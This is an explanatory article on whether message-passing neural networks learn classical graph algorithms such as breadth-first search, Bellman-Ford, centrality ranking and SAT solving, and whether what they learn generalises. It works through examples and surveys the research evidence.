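# Whether neural networks learn classical graph algorithms from examples, and whether what they learn carries over to unseen instances

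## Message-passing networks, graph algorithms and what counts as learning one

A graph algorithm is a fixed procedure for answering questions about things and the links between them, such as which route between two towns is shortest or which computers a message can reach. Computer scientists have had good algorithms for many of these questions since the 1950s, and can prove that these algorithms give the right answer on every input. The builders of a neural network adjust its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs match a set of examples, rather than writing a procedure themselves.

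Neural algorithmic reasoning is the research field that trains networks to carry out algorithms with their own internal computation. Researchers hope that a network will acquire the algorithm's reliability as well as its answers. *Neural algorithmic reasoning*, an essay in The Gradient by a researcher who has worked on the problem since 2019, warns that networks may instead fit the peculiarities of their training inputs and learn "clever hacks" in place of the procedure. Such a hack is usually called a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training data without carrying out the intended procedure.

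### Two algorithms on one small graph

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and the degree of a node is the number of its edges. An edge may have a weight, a number that can stand for a length, a travel time or a price. An instance is one concrete input to an algorithm, here a graph, its weights and a chosen starting node.

An example graph has four nodes, s, a, b and c, and four edges: s–a of weight 1, s–b of weight 4, a–b of weight 2 and b–c of weight 1. Node b has degree 3 and node c has degree 1.

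Breadth-first search finds every node reachable from the source s, working outwards in layers. In the version relevant to neural networks, all nodes update at once. Each node holds one bit, which starts at 1 for the source and 0 for every other node. At each step, a node's bit becomes 1 if any neighbour's bit is already 1, and it never returns to 0. The algorithm does not use edge weights.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest distances. Each node holds the length of the best route from s found so far, which is 0 for s itself and infinity for the rest. At every step, each node v looks at each neighbour u, adds the weight of the edge between them to u's current value, and keeps the smallest result if it beats the old one:

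$$x_v \leftarrow \min\Big(x_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} (x_u + w_{uv})\Big)$$

Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $w_{uv}$ is the weight of the edge $uv$. The two algorithms run as follows on the example.

| After step | Reached by breadth-first search | Bellman-Ford: s | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | s | 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| 1 | s, a, b | 0 | 1 | 4 | ∞ |
| 2 | s, a, b, c | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
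| 3 | no change | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At step 2, node b's distance drops to 3, because the path through a has length 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than the direct edge. Node c updates at the same time, using b's old value of 4, and gets 5. At step 3, c receives b's new value and drops to 4. Breadth-first search finished with c at step 2 because the path s–b–c has two edges, but the path with the smallest total weight, s–a–b–c, has three. In general, after k steps Bellman-Ford has the right distance for every node whose shortest path uses at most k edges, so with positive weights a graph of n nodes never needs more than n − 1 steps.

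### The message-passing update

Most of the networks in this field are message-passing networks. Such a network keeps a vector, a short list of numbers, at each node and repeatedly updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) gave the scheme its usual form and fitted at least eight earlier models into it. Write $h_v^{(t)}$ for the vector at node v after step t. One step is then

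$$m_v^{(t)} = \bigoplus_{u \in N(v)} M\big(h_v^{(t-1)}, h_u^{(t-1)}, w_{uv}\big), \qquad h_v^{(t)} = U\big(h_v^{(t-1)}, m_v^{(t)}\big).$$

The message function M computes a message for each edge from the vectors at its two ends and the edge's weight. The aggregator $\bigoplus$ combines all messages arriving at v into one vector by taking their sum, mean, maximum or minimum. The update function U then merges the result with v's old vector. If the task requires one answer about the whole graph, a readout function combines the final vectors of all nodes, for instance by adding them up. M, U and the readout are small neural networks, and training sets their weights.

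Bellman-Ford fits this message-passing form. Each node's vector holds a single number, its current distance. M returns $h_u + w_{uv}$, the aggregator takes the minimum, and U keeps the smaller of the old value and the new one, which is exactly the rule above. Breadth-first search fits as well, with M passing on the neighbour's bit and the aggregator and U each taking a maximum. This correspondence, called algorithmic alignment, is the main reason for expecting message-passing networks to learn these algorithms. It shows only that suitable functions exist, and training still has to start from random weights and find functions that add and compare in the right way.

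A trained network of this kind can run on a graph of any size, because M processes one edge at a time, U processes one node at a time, and the aggregator accepts any number of messages. A network trained on 20-node graphs can therefore run on a 1,000-node graph without any change.

After t message-passing steps, a node's vector can depend only on nodes at most t edges away, so a large graph may need more steps than any training graph did. A conventional stack of layers, each with its own weights, has a fixed number of steps. In *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*, Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) instead applied one message-passing block, the processor, repeatedly, with a small second network that determines after each step whether to stop. The vectors that the processor carries from one step to the next are its hidden state. An encoder turns the inputs into vectors before each step,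 and a decoder turns the vectors back into readable values such as distances.

The answers can still be wrong. A larger graph has longer distances and nodes with more neighbors, and it needs more rounds of message passing, over which small errors can add up. The learned functions may also never have been trained on numbers that large.

### Nodes that the network cannot separate

Jegelka (2022), in *Theory of Graph Neural Networks*, uses computation trees to explain a limit on message-passing networks that training cannot remove. A node's computation tree has the node at the root, its neighbours below it, each neighbour's neighbours below that, and so on for as many levels as the network has steps. (The root reappears two levels down, since it is a neighbour of its neighbours.) The tree contains everything that can influence the node's vector, so if two nodes have identical trees, with the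 same input features in the same places, the network gives them identical vectors, whatever its weights.

Message-passing networks cannot compute betweenness on every graph if all nodes start with the same vector. A node's betweenness measures how often it lies on shortest paths between other nodes, with each pair's count split equally among its shortest paths. In a graph made up of three separate pieces, a ring of six nodes and two triangles, every node has degree 2. Each node therefore receives two equal messages at the first step, and all twelve end up with the same new vector. The same happens at every later step, so the network must give all twelve nodes the same output. But the triangle nodes have betweenness 0, because every pair of nodes in a triangle is adjacent, while the ring nodes have betweenness 2. Each ring node lies on the only shortest path between its two neighbours and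 on one of the two shortest paths for two further pairs, which makes 1 + ½ + ½ = 2.

*A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the same thing happens with any two graphs of equal size in which every node has the same degree, and with some less regular graphs, such as the structures of the molecules decalin and bicyclopentyl. In *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed that message-passing networks can separate at most those graphs that the Weisfeiler-Lehman test separates. This test is an old procedure that repeatedly recolours each node according to its own colour and the colours of its neighbours. To match the test, a network's aggregator must not lose information. A sum can preserve the full collection of messages, while a mean can preserve only their proportions and a maximum only which messages occurred.

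By that measure the maximum is the weakest of the three, but it suits shortest paths, where a node's distance depends on the best offer from its neighbours and not on the number of offers. The symmetry limit, which prevents message passing from distinguishing nodes with identical trees, does no harm here either. Marking the source with a 0 already breaks many ties, and because Bellman-Ford is itself a message-passing computation, two nodes with identical trees must be the same distance from the source. The limit becomes a problem for quantities such as betweenness, which depend on how paths join up across the whole graph.

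*Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) lists the usual ways around this limit: adding features that describe a node's position, adding random numbers that make identical nodes different, or running the network on the subgraph around each node. Jegelka reports that a message-passing network can in principle compute anything computable on a connected graph if the nodes have unique identifiers and the network has enough steps, sufficiently wide vectors and powerful enough message and update functions. However, the network can also learn patterns in the identifiers that don't carry over to other graphs. Theorems show that the plain architecture cannot perform many other tasks either.

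### What the network gets to learn from

Training compares the network's output with a target, and targets vary in how much detail they contain. The sparsest is a single yes-or-no label for the whole instance, such as the answer to "is every node within distance 4 of s?" for the example graph. A richer target gives the final answer at each node, here 0, 1, 3 and 4. The richest also gives the algorithm's intermediate states, so it includes every row of the table above. Researchers call an intermediate state a hint when it is used as a training target.

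With hints, training minimises the error on the final output plus the sum of the errors at all the steps. During training the network may receive the correct hint as input to the next step, but in use it has to continue from its own predictions, so an early mistake feeds into every later step. Veličković and colleagues argued for supervising the steps because training only on solutions leaves the network "complete freedom" in how it gets from input to answer.

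That freedom is central to a position paper that tries to settle what the field is about, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Requires a Clear Scope, Theoretical Foundations, and Empirical Rigor* (He, Nerem and colleagues, March 2026). The paper defines a neural algorithmic reasoning system as a pipeline of neural networks that learns to carry out an algorithmic procedure by its own internal computation, without calling an external algorithm. The system must also have an algorithmic bias, a design feature that pushes the network towards algorithm-like computation. This bias may come from the architecture, from hints, or from a curriculum that teaches simple operations first. A network that estimates road lengths and passes them to an ordinary shortest-path program falls outside the definition, because the program finds the path. A general-purpose predictor trained on the same task without an algorithmic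 bias is also excluded.

The same paper contrasts learning a process with learning an outcome. Process-centric work aims at a reusable procedure of many steps. Outcome-centric work treats the problem as a black box and predicts solutions directly, which is often effective but, according to He and colleagues, relies on pattern matching rather than executing an algorithm. The distinction is useful for describing what researchers aim for, but whether a trained network matches patterns or executes an algorithm needs testing case by case, because the training target does not determine which it does.

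In *Mind The Gap*, Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025) trained one type of message-passing network on breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, with and without hints, and tested it on graphs larger than the training graphs. Average accuracy on breadth-first search was 94.8% with hints and 98.7% without. On Bellman-Ford it was 86.6% with hints and 90.1% without. The averages with hints combine runs with somewhat different settings, so they are poor evidence that hints lower accuracy. Still, the results make it hard to argue that hints are the reason a network works on larger graphs.

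### What "unseen" can mean

Researchers generate training instances by a random process, the training distribution, which determines the graphs' sizes, shapes and weights. Claims that a network "generalises" mean quite different things depending on how far the test instances differ from that distribution.

The easiest test uses new graphs drawn from the same process as the training graphs, and a network that relies on a shortcut can easily pass it. The most common test uses larger graphs, and success on it is called size generalisation. A third test keeps the size the same but changes the family of graphs, for example from random graphs to road-like grids or trees. A fourth requires longer computations, which people easily confuse with larger graphs. Breadth-first search from the hub of a star with a thousand outer nodes finishes after one step, while a search from one end of a twenty-node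 chain takes nineteen steps to reach the other. A fifth test uses other problems encoded in the same form, such as a graph-colouring puzzle rewritten as a logical formula and given to a network trained on random formulas.

Test instances that training would rarely or never produce are called out-of-distribution. He et al. complain that the field mostly tests changes in size, and they ask for separate, controlled tests of graph structure, reasoning depth and input encoding.

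### The right function and the right procedure

If a network returns 0, 1, 3 and 4 on the example graph and correct distances on every other graph anybody tries, it computes the right function as far as the tests show. But it may not be using Bellman-Ford. Dijkstra's algorithm, another textbook method, produces the same four distances by finalising one node at a time in order of distance from the source. It never gives c the value 5, because it passes on b's distance only once that distance is final, and by then it is 3. Telling the two algorithms apart on this graph therefore requires looking at intermediate values, such as the 5 that Bellman-Ford gives c at step 2.

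Saldyt and Kambhampati use "effectiveness" to mean right answers and "faithfulness" to mean that the network's internal mechanism matches the algorithm's. Faithful execution in this sense requires the intermediate states to agree as well as the results. A network that had learned Dijkstra's method would be unfaithful to Bellman-Ford but perfectly reliable. If a network instead imitated every Bellman-Ford step with a slight error, it would be nearly faithful for a while but wrong by the end of a long computation.

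The procedure a network uses matters because a test can cover only finitely many graphs. Bellman-Ford is correct on all graphs with positive weights, so good evidence that a network executes it would be a reason to trust the network on untested graphs. A high test score alone supports trust only on graphs like those in the test. Researchers have offered five kinds of evidence on these questions, but none is conclusive.

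### What each kind of evidence can establish

Extrapolation, meaning correct answers on instances beyond the training range, is direct evidence about the function a network has learned, but success in one direction is weak evidence of success in others. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, re-examined DT-Net, an earlier network that reads a maze as an image and marks the path from start to goal. A maze is also a graph, with cells as nodes and openings as edges, though DT-Net is not strictly a message-passing network. DT-Net was trained on 9 × 9 mazes and, given 3,000 rounds of computation, solved all 100 test mazes at 99 × 99. This result tests extrapolation only in maze size, so it is weaker evidence of a learned algorithm than it can look.

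A hundredfold increase in maze area had caused no trouble, but in every training maze the start lay in a dead end. When the researchers let the start have several open neighbours, accuracy on mazes of the original 9 × 9 size fell from 1.00 to 0.72. Accuracy also fell steeply when the mazes contained loops.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks that apply one block of layers repeatedly, then ran the block for more rounds at test time. On the task of computing running sums modulo two over a string of bits, networks trained on 32-bit strings got only 25% to 35% of 40-bit strings right when run for about as many rounds as in training, but more than 90% with additional rounds. Networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes using 20 rounds solved about half of the 13 × 13 test mazes, and some of these networks solved more than 70% with five more rounds.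 Comparable networks without a reusable block could not improve this way. The gains suggest that each round brings the network closer to a solution, as a step of an algorithm would.

They do not identify the algorithm or show that it is correct. On mazes with loops, Knutson and colleagues found that DT-Net gained nothing from running beyond 30 rounds. Their best guess was that it used dead-end filling, which blocks off blind alleys until only the route remains but does not remove loops. DT-Net's output agreed with dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes, including many on which both were wrong. Shared errors are better evidence of a shared procedure than shared successes. But dead-end filling works when the start is not in a dead end, and DT-Net often fails in that case, so the researchers concluded that it had learned the method only approximately.

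Decoding a network's hidden state after each step and comparing it with the algorithm's state at that step tests more directly whether the network follows the algorithm's procedure. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, did this for insertion sort, which orders a list by moving one item at a time into place. They used a standard network that treats the list as a graph with one node per item, and trained it with hints, meaning that the algorithm's intermediate steps were also training targets. They then applied the network's final decoder early on 64 lists of 16 numbers. It gave a fully sorted list in 32 cases after 4 steps and in 52 after 10, whereas real insertion sort finished none of the lists before step 14. The network was therefore not running insertion sort, despite the hints. Training had quickly reduced the error on the final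 output but hardly reduced the error on the hints. The published training curves cover only 1,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 in Saldyt and Kambhampati's runs on the same benchmark, so longer training might have narrowed the difference.

A mismatch like this one is more informative than a match would be. Even if a decoder can read b's distance from the hidden state, the network may compute its answer from something else and produce the hint separately. But a mismatch isn't conclusive either, because a network can store the right quantity in a form that the decoder misses. Saldyt and Kambhampati set a network's weights by hand so that it executes breadth-first search exactly, then compared its internal attention pattern (which neighbours each node draws on) with those of trained networks. The patterns were slightly similar in early steps and then diverged, even where the trained network's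 answers were nearly perfect. However, there are other ways to write the algorithm into a network, so the trained networks may have been executing it in a different form.

One has to intervene on the network to find out what it uses. The easy way is to change the input. If the weight of a–b is raised from 2 to 5, the distances of b and c should become 4 and 5. Every correct algorithm gives these distances, so this again tests only the function the network computes. Changing the hidden state is a more specific test. If b's stored distance after step 2 is overwritten with 1, Bellman-Ford must give c the value 2 at step 3, and so should a network that executes Bellman-Ford. Researchers also remove parts of the network to see which connections its behaviour depends on.

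More than one explanation of a network can score perfectly on such tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough that the candidate explanations could be enumerated. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many different subnetworks reproduced its behaviour without error. The paper tested only two candidate algorithms, and both passed the intervention tests perfectly, each at several places in the network. The ambiguity is probably less severe for a graph algorithm with dozens of intermediate values, because a false explanation would have to match many more values, but it may not disappear. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats agreement under intervention as necessary but not sufficient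 for a valid interpretation.

A network's procedure can also be described at different levels of detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on the same arithmetic task can share an abstract algorithm even when their detailed circuits differ. Whether a network "runs Bellman-Ford" may therefore depend on whether it is described in terms of distances or individual weights.

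Only a proof can cover all instances at once. *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?* (Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a suitable finite training set is enough for certain algorithms. Any network of the right type whose training loss on that set is small enough comes within a chosen error of the algorithm's output on every instance in the domain, including graphs of any size. The training set must represent the whole domain, the loss must include a term that penalises networks whose output can change too abruptly, and the target must be something the network can approximate. The theorem constrains the network's outputs but not the procedure that produces them, and it assumes a small loss without showing that training will reach one.

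That last step can fail even when a perfect solution is known. Saldyt and Kambhampati built an exact Bellman-Ford network by hand with about 500 weights and four numbers per node. In the same study, trained networks of the standard size, with about five million weights, averaged 86.6% on larger graphs, and the best reached 92.2%.

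## Ranking the nodes of a network by centrality

A centrality measure scores each node of a network by how important its position is. Analysts use these scores to find influential people in a social network or weak points in a power grid, and they often need only the ranking. Some measures require one addition per edge, while others require a search from every node. A neural network trained to predict several measures therefore has both easy and hard targets on the same graphs.

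### Four centralities and how to compute them

Degree centrality is simply a node's degree. Closeness is high for nodes that are a short distance from all others, and betweenness is high for nodes that lie on many shortest paths. Eigenvector centrality is circular by design, since a node scores highly if its neighbours do. For a connected graph with n nodes, the last three are

$$\text{closeness}(v)=\frac{n-1}{\sum_u d(v,u)},\qquad \text{betweenness}(v)=\sum_{s<t}\frac{\sigma_{st}(v)}{\sigma_{st}},\qquad x_v=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_{u\in N(v)}x_u.$$

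Here $d(v,u)$ is the number of edges on a shortest path from $v$ to $u$, $\sigma_{st}$ is the number of shortest paths between $s$ and $t$, and $\sigma_{st}(v)$ is the number of those that pass through $v$. The constant $\lambda$ is the largest value for which the third equation has a solution with positive scores $x_v$.

These measures can rank the same nodes very differently. For example, a network might have two groups of four nodes, with an edge between every two members of a group, and a ninth node, the bridge, with one edge into each group. The two nodes next to the bridge are the connectors.

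| Node | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector (largest = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | 16 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Each connector | 4 | 15 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Each of the other six | 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The shortest path between each of the 16 pairs of nodes from different groups runs through the bridge, so the bridge ranks first by betweenness. It ranks last by degree. Twenty pairs of nodes differ in betweenness. Ranking by degree puts 12 of them in the correct order, with each connector above each of the six ordinary members, and reverses the 8 pairs that include the bridge. Kendall's τ, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here it is 12/20 − 8/20 = 0.2. Identical rankings have τ = 1, and unrelated ones have τ near 0. Variants of τ differ in how they treat ties.

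Degree takes one pass over the edges, and closeness takes a breadth-first search from every node. Betweenness is harder because a graph can have far too many shortest paths to list. Brandes' algorithm, which *Centralities for Networks with Consumable Resources* (2019) summarises, avoids listing them. From each source s it runs a breadth-first search that counts the shortest paths to every node. It then works back from the farthest nodes and computes how much s depends on each node v:

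$$\delta_s(v)=\sum_{w}\frac{\sigma_{sv}}{\sigma_{sw}}\big(1+\delta_s(w)\big).$$

The sum covers the nodes w that come directly after v on a shortest path from s. The 1 stands for w as a destination, and $\delta_s(w)$ stands for the destinations beyond it. If s is an ordinary member of the left group, the ordinary members on the right have dependency 0, their connector has 3, the bridge has 4 and the left connector has 5. The bridge's dependency is 4 for each of the eight other nodes taken as s, for a total of 32. This is halved to 16 because each pair is counted once from either end. For a graph with m edges, the running time grows as n × m.

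Power iteration computes eigenvector centrality. It gives every node the value 1, then repeatedly replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values, rescaling to keep the numbers manageable. In the example, without rescaling, the bridge has value 2 after one step, the connectors 4 and the other nodes 3, which are their degrees. After two steps the values are 8, 11 and 10. About a hundred steps usually give enough precision to tell nodes apart, according to the 2018 tutorial *Machine Learning in Network Centrality Measures*.

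Degree and eigenvector centrality therefore suit a message-passing network that sums its messages. Summing once over a node's neighbours gives its degree, and power iteration, which computes eigenvector centrality, repeats that step. Closeness and betweenness are a poor fit because their algorithms keep a separate record for each source node.

### One network for four rankings

Avelar, Lemos and colleagues (2018), in *Multitask Learning on Graph Neural Networks*, trained a single network to rank nodes by all four measures. Its design resembles that of NeuroSAT, a network that predicts whether logical formulas are satisfiable. Every node starts with the same learned vector of 64 numbers, so the network's only input is the graph's structure. For 32 steps, nodes send one set of messages along the direction of the edges and another against it. The network sums the messages arriving at each node,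 and a recurrent unit with its own memory updates the node's vector.

After the last step, a comparison network for each centrality takes the vectors of two nodes and outputs the probability that the first ranks strictly higher. Training covers all pairs of nodes in a graph. The researchers also tried to predict the centrality values directly, but comparing nodes worked better. Even if every comparison were correct, the network would give only the order of the nodes, not their centrality values.

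Because all nodes start alike, this network cannot distinguish between nodes with identical computation trees. Random graphs rarely have this much symmetry, so this limit probably explains few of the network's errors.

The training set contained 16,384 graphs of 32 to 128 nodes, 4,096 from each of four families. Erdős–Rényi graphs include each possible edge with probability 0.25. Watts–Strogatz graphs start as a ring in which each node is connected to its four nearest neighbours, and some edges are then moved to random places. Holme–Kim graphs grow one node at a time, with new nodes more likely to connect to well-connected ones, and contain extra triangles. The fourth family consists of random trees with a few high-degree nodes.

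| Accuracy of comparisons | New graphs, same families | Two unseen families | Best real network | Worst real network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Betweenness | 87% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| Closeness | 85% | 81% | 83% | 51% |
| Degree | 96% | 83% | 86% | 69% |
| Eigenvector | 89% | 81% | 79% | 53% |
| Average | 89% | 80% | 83% | 61% |

Accuracy averaged 78% on graphs of 128 to 512 nodes from the same families as the training graphs. The six real networks had about 1,200 to 4,000 nodes. Results were best on socfb-haverford76, a Facebook network from one college, and worst on ego-Facebook, another Facebook network. According to the paper's text, the worst figures were for ca-GrQc, a network of scientific collaborations, but the average for ca-GrQc in the paper's table is 74%.

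Avelar and colleagues compare these figures with 50% for random guessing. That is a low baseline, particularly for degree, where ties are common. When two nodes tie, neither is strictly higher, so the right answer is "no" whichever order they are compared in. A network that always answered "no" would therefore score above 50%.

The researchers also trained a separate network for each centrality. For eigenvector centrality, the joint network scored 89% and the separate one 87% on new graphs from the training families. On socfb-haverford76 the joint network scored 79% and the separate one 54%, while on ego-Facebook they scored 53% and 73%. If both had learned power iteration, their scores would not diverge like this. The training graphs evidently did little to determine how either network would behave on real-world graphs.

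### Degree as a test of what training finds

Degree is the best test case here because it has a simple exact solution. If every node sends the message 1, the sum at each node after the first step is its degree. The recurrent unit then only has to keep that number for the remaining 31 steps, and the comparison network has to subtract one degree from another. Such a network would be right on graphs of any size or family.

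The network did not learn to compute degree by counting edges, which would have given 100% accuracy. Its accuracy on degree was 96% on graphs like the training graphs and 83% on the unseen families. Most of the additional errors were failures to identify that one node had a higher degree than the other. The network identified such differences in only 75% of cases, down from 93%. The separate network trained on degree alone also fell, from 97% to 84%, so competition from the other three tasks was not the cause.

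The unseen families were also fairly ordinary. They were the shell graph, which arranges nodes in concentric layers, and the Barabási–Albert model, which is the Holme–Kim model without its extra triangles. A drop of 13 points on such graphs suggests that the network had learned a function that ranks nodes by degree well on the training mixture, but had not learned to isolate the count of each node's neighbours.

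The short training run may have contributed. According to the paper, it made 1,024 weight updates and used each graph about twice on average, and the researchers stopped there to prevent overfitting. The recurrent unit's layer normalisation may also have contributed, because it rescales the entries of a vector to a standard spread, which can make a sum of 41 equal messages look almost the same as a sum of 40. Either way, the fact that an architecture can represent an exact solution is weak evidence that training will find it, and theorists have also studied this gap using degree. This matters more for betweenness, where no comparably simple solution is available.

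### How well would degree alone do?

Centrality measures correlate with one another, so a neural network could rank nodes fairly well by closeness or betweenness even if it had learned only an approximation of degree. Avelar and colleagues acknowledge the correlations and cite *Correlations among centrality measures in complex networks*, which found a strong correlation between degree and betweenness. But they do not report how a ranking by degree would score on their test graphs.

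Results in *An Analysis of Centrality Measures for Complex and Social Networks* (Grando, Noble and Lamb, 2018) can be used to estimate how well degree alone ranks nodes. Over 7,165 synthetic graphs, degree had an average τ of 0.78 with betweenness and 0.79 with both closeness and eigenvector centrality. If no nodes tied, a τ of 0.78 would mean that degree orders (1 + 0.78)/2 = 89% of pairs correctly. With ties the figure is somewhat lower, about 85% if degree ties on a fifth of the pairs and a coin flip decides each of those. The trained network scored 87% on betweenness, 85% on closeness and 89% on eigenvector centrality, so it may have done little or no better than ranking nodes by their number of edges.

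The comparison is rough because the correlations vary by graph family. Grando and colleagues found them about 20% below average on small-world and scale-free graphs, so degree would be a weaker baseline there. The 2018 training set included graphs of both kinds.

Results on real networks are similar. Bi, Jiao and Zhou (2025), in *Performances and Correlations of Centrality Measures in Complex Networks*, compared 16 measures on 80 real networks, including two of the six that Avelar and colleagues used. Degree belongs to one group of closely related measures, and closeness and eigenvector centrality to another. Correlations between the two groups were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, which means that a measure from one group puts 75% to 85% of node pairs in the same order as a measure from the other. Averaged over Avelar and colleagues' six real networks, the trained network ordered 72% of pairs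 correctly for closeness and 68% for eigenvector centrality, so degree alone would probably have done better. A learned method has more room to improve on degree for betweenness, which correlated more weakly with the other measures in Bi and colleagues' data.

### What the node vectors show

To see how the network arrives at its answers, Avelar and colleagues reduced each node's 64-number vector to a single number by principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most. They plotted this number against eigenvector centrality at successive steps for a Watts–Strogatz graph. All nodes start at the same point. They soon separate into five groups, with low-ranking nodes at one end and high-ranking ones at the other. Over later steps the groups spread out until the points roughly follow a line. The researchers conclude that the network repeatedly reorders the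 nodes to align their vectors with centrality.

Much of this pattern would appear in any network of this design. After one step, a node's vector can depend only on its degree, so the five early groups probably correspond to five different degrees. Each further step adds information from one edge further away, which splits the groups again whatever the weights are. But the alignment with eigenvector centrality comes from training. It is consistent with power iteration, which also starts with degree and refines it, but equally consistent with any other method that gradually uses a wider neighbourhood.

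Comparing the vectors with power iteration's values at each step would help to tell these apart, as would running the network for more than 32 steps to see whether its rankings improve, but the paper does neither. It notes that the pattern varies between graph families. Avelar, Lemos and colleagues (2019) were more reserved on their conference poster for *Multitask Learning on Graph Neural Networks*, where they called the results of this analysis "mixed" and reported "erratic behaviour" in some cases. The plots show that the node vectors change gradually, but this is weak evidence that the network learned an iterative algorithm.

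### Later estimators

Later work has mostly kept the ranking as its target and focused on speed and larger graphs. *Learning to Identify High Betweenness Centrality Nodes from Scratch* (2019) introduced DrBC, which ranked nodes well on synthetic graphs larger than those it was trained on. *Node Centrality Approximation For Large Networks Based On Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) covers both closeness and betweenness. The most useful tests are in two papers from 2026. In both, the networks are trained on pairs of nodes and penalised for ordering them wrongly, so they approximate the ranking and do not compute the centrality measure.

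*Graph Neural Networks for Scalable and Transferable Node Centrality Approximation* (Sana, Mantica and Imbrici, 2026) includes the comparison with degree that was missing in 2018. On new Erdős–Rényi graphs of 200 nodes, the same kind as in training, the trained network reached a τ of 0.851 for betweenness and 0.894 for closeness. Ranking nodes by degree, the number of edges each node has, did better on both measures, with 0.886 and 0.923, and took less than a hundredth of the time. The researchers nevertheless call the accuracies comparable.

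They then tested betweenness on Barabási–Albert graphs and on graphs made up of communities with few links between them. They also trained a second network on all three families.

| τ for betweenness | Trained on Erdős–Rényi only | Trained on all three families | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.869 |
| Barabási–Albert | 0.811 | 0.920 | 0.865 |
| Communities | 0.552 | 0.861 | 0.868 |

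Training on varied graphs removed most of the loss, but the improved network clearly beats ranking by degree only on Barabási–Albert graphs. Its training also included graphs with communities, so its success on them does not show transfer to an unseen family. Closeness transferred worse. The score of the network trained on Erdős–Rényi graphs fell from 0.880 to 0.285 on graphs with communities, and scores on three real networks ranged from 0.108 to 0.703. Sana and colleagues explain that distances in Erdős–Rényi graphs are short and similar, so a node's immediate surroundings are a good guide to its closeness. In a graph with communities, nodes with similar surroundings can be at very different distances from the rest. If they are right, the network had learned a shortcut. Another network reached 0.938 on graphs of 5,000 nodes, but it had trained on graphs of that size, so the result does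 not show that it generalises to other sizes.

One design, with two message-passing pathways, five layers and summed outputs, appears twice in their tests of design choices. The two entries have similar τ on Erdős–Rényi graphs (0.827 and 0.798) but very different τ on graphs with communities (0.679 and 0.351). As with the joint and separate networks of 2018, similar scores on familiar graphs did not guarantee similar behaviour elsewhere.

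Dachille, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Degree-Mass Message Passing for Betweenness Ranking in Directed and Undirected Networks*, use the link between degree and betweenness in their method. Each node's input is its degree and a series of "degree masses", which sum the degrees of nodes reachable by short walks, counting a node once for each walk that reaches it. The idea draws on *Correlation between centrality metrics and their application to the opinion model* (2014), which found that such sums correlate with closeness, betweenness and eigenvector centrality in 34 real networks. The neural network has two message-passing layers and only 1,297 weights. They trained it on 30 synthetic graphs of 100,000 nodes. A hand-written rule first removes nodes that cannot lie on a shortest path between other nodes, such as those with a single neighbour.

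On 14 real networks with up to 4.8 million nodes, its average τ was 0.855, and it beat every competing method on each network. It transferred far better than in 2018, across both sizes and kinds of network. The average was still 0.818 with degree masses alone and no message passing, and 0.847 with message passing and plain degree as the only input. Most of the ranking can therefore be predicted from the degrees in a node's neighbourhood. The score varied widely between networks, from 0.993 on a network of Wikipedia discussions to 0.631 on one of links between Wikipedia articles.

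Dachille and colleagues also ran KADABRA, an algorithm that samples shortest paths until its estimate of every node's betweenness is probably within a chosen error, here 0.01. Its average τ was only 0.299, presumably because most nodes in a large network have scores so close together that an error of 0.01 changes their order. Sampling more paths would reduce the error towards zero but take longer. The learned estimator ranks nodes far better and takes about a second per network on average, but it has no error bound and no setting that would bring its estimates closer to the true values.

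## Deciding satisfiability from yes-or-no labels

The centrality networks learned from a correct answer for every pair of nodes. NeuroSAT, whose design they resemble, learned from only one yes-or-no label per logical formula. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues built it to see how far a neural network can learn precise logical reasoning (*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, 2018).

A formula in the satisfiability problem is made of clauses, whose variables are either true or false. A clause is a list of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of truth values to its variables makes every clause true. The problem is NP-complete, so any search problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as colouring a map, can be translated into it. Conventional solvers handle many practical formulas with millions of variables.

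A single satisfying assignment proves a "yes" answer, and anyone can check it clause by clause. A proof of "no" has to rule out all $2^n$ assignments of the n variables.

### Formulas that differ in one literal

The clauses (1 or 2), (1 or not-2), (not-1 or 2) and (not-1 or not-2) cannot all be true. The first two can both be true only if variable 1 is true, and the last two only if it is false. If the last clause becomes (not-1 or 2), a copy of the third, setting both variables to true makes all four clauses true.

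| Variable 1 | Variable 2 | False clauses if the last is (not-1 or not-2) | False clauses if the last is (not-1 or 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1 | 0 |
| true | false | 1 | 2 |
| false | true | 1 | 1 |
| false | false | 1 | 1 |

Selsam and colleagues built their training data from pairs like this. Their generator, SR(n), adds random clauses over n variables one at a time. Each clause has a little over four literals on average, and each literal is negated with probability one half. After each addition, a conventional solver checks whether the formula still has a solution. As soon as a clause makes the formula unsatisfiable, the generator saves the formula, then negates one literal in that clause and saves the result too. The altered formula is satisfiable because every solution of the earlier clauses made all the literals of the last clause false, so negating any one of them makes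 that clause true.

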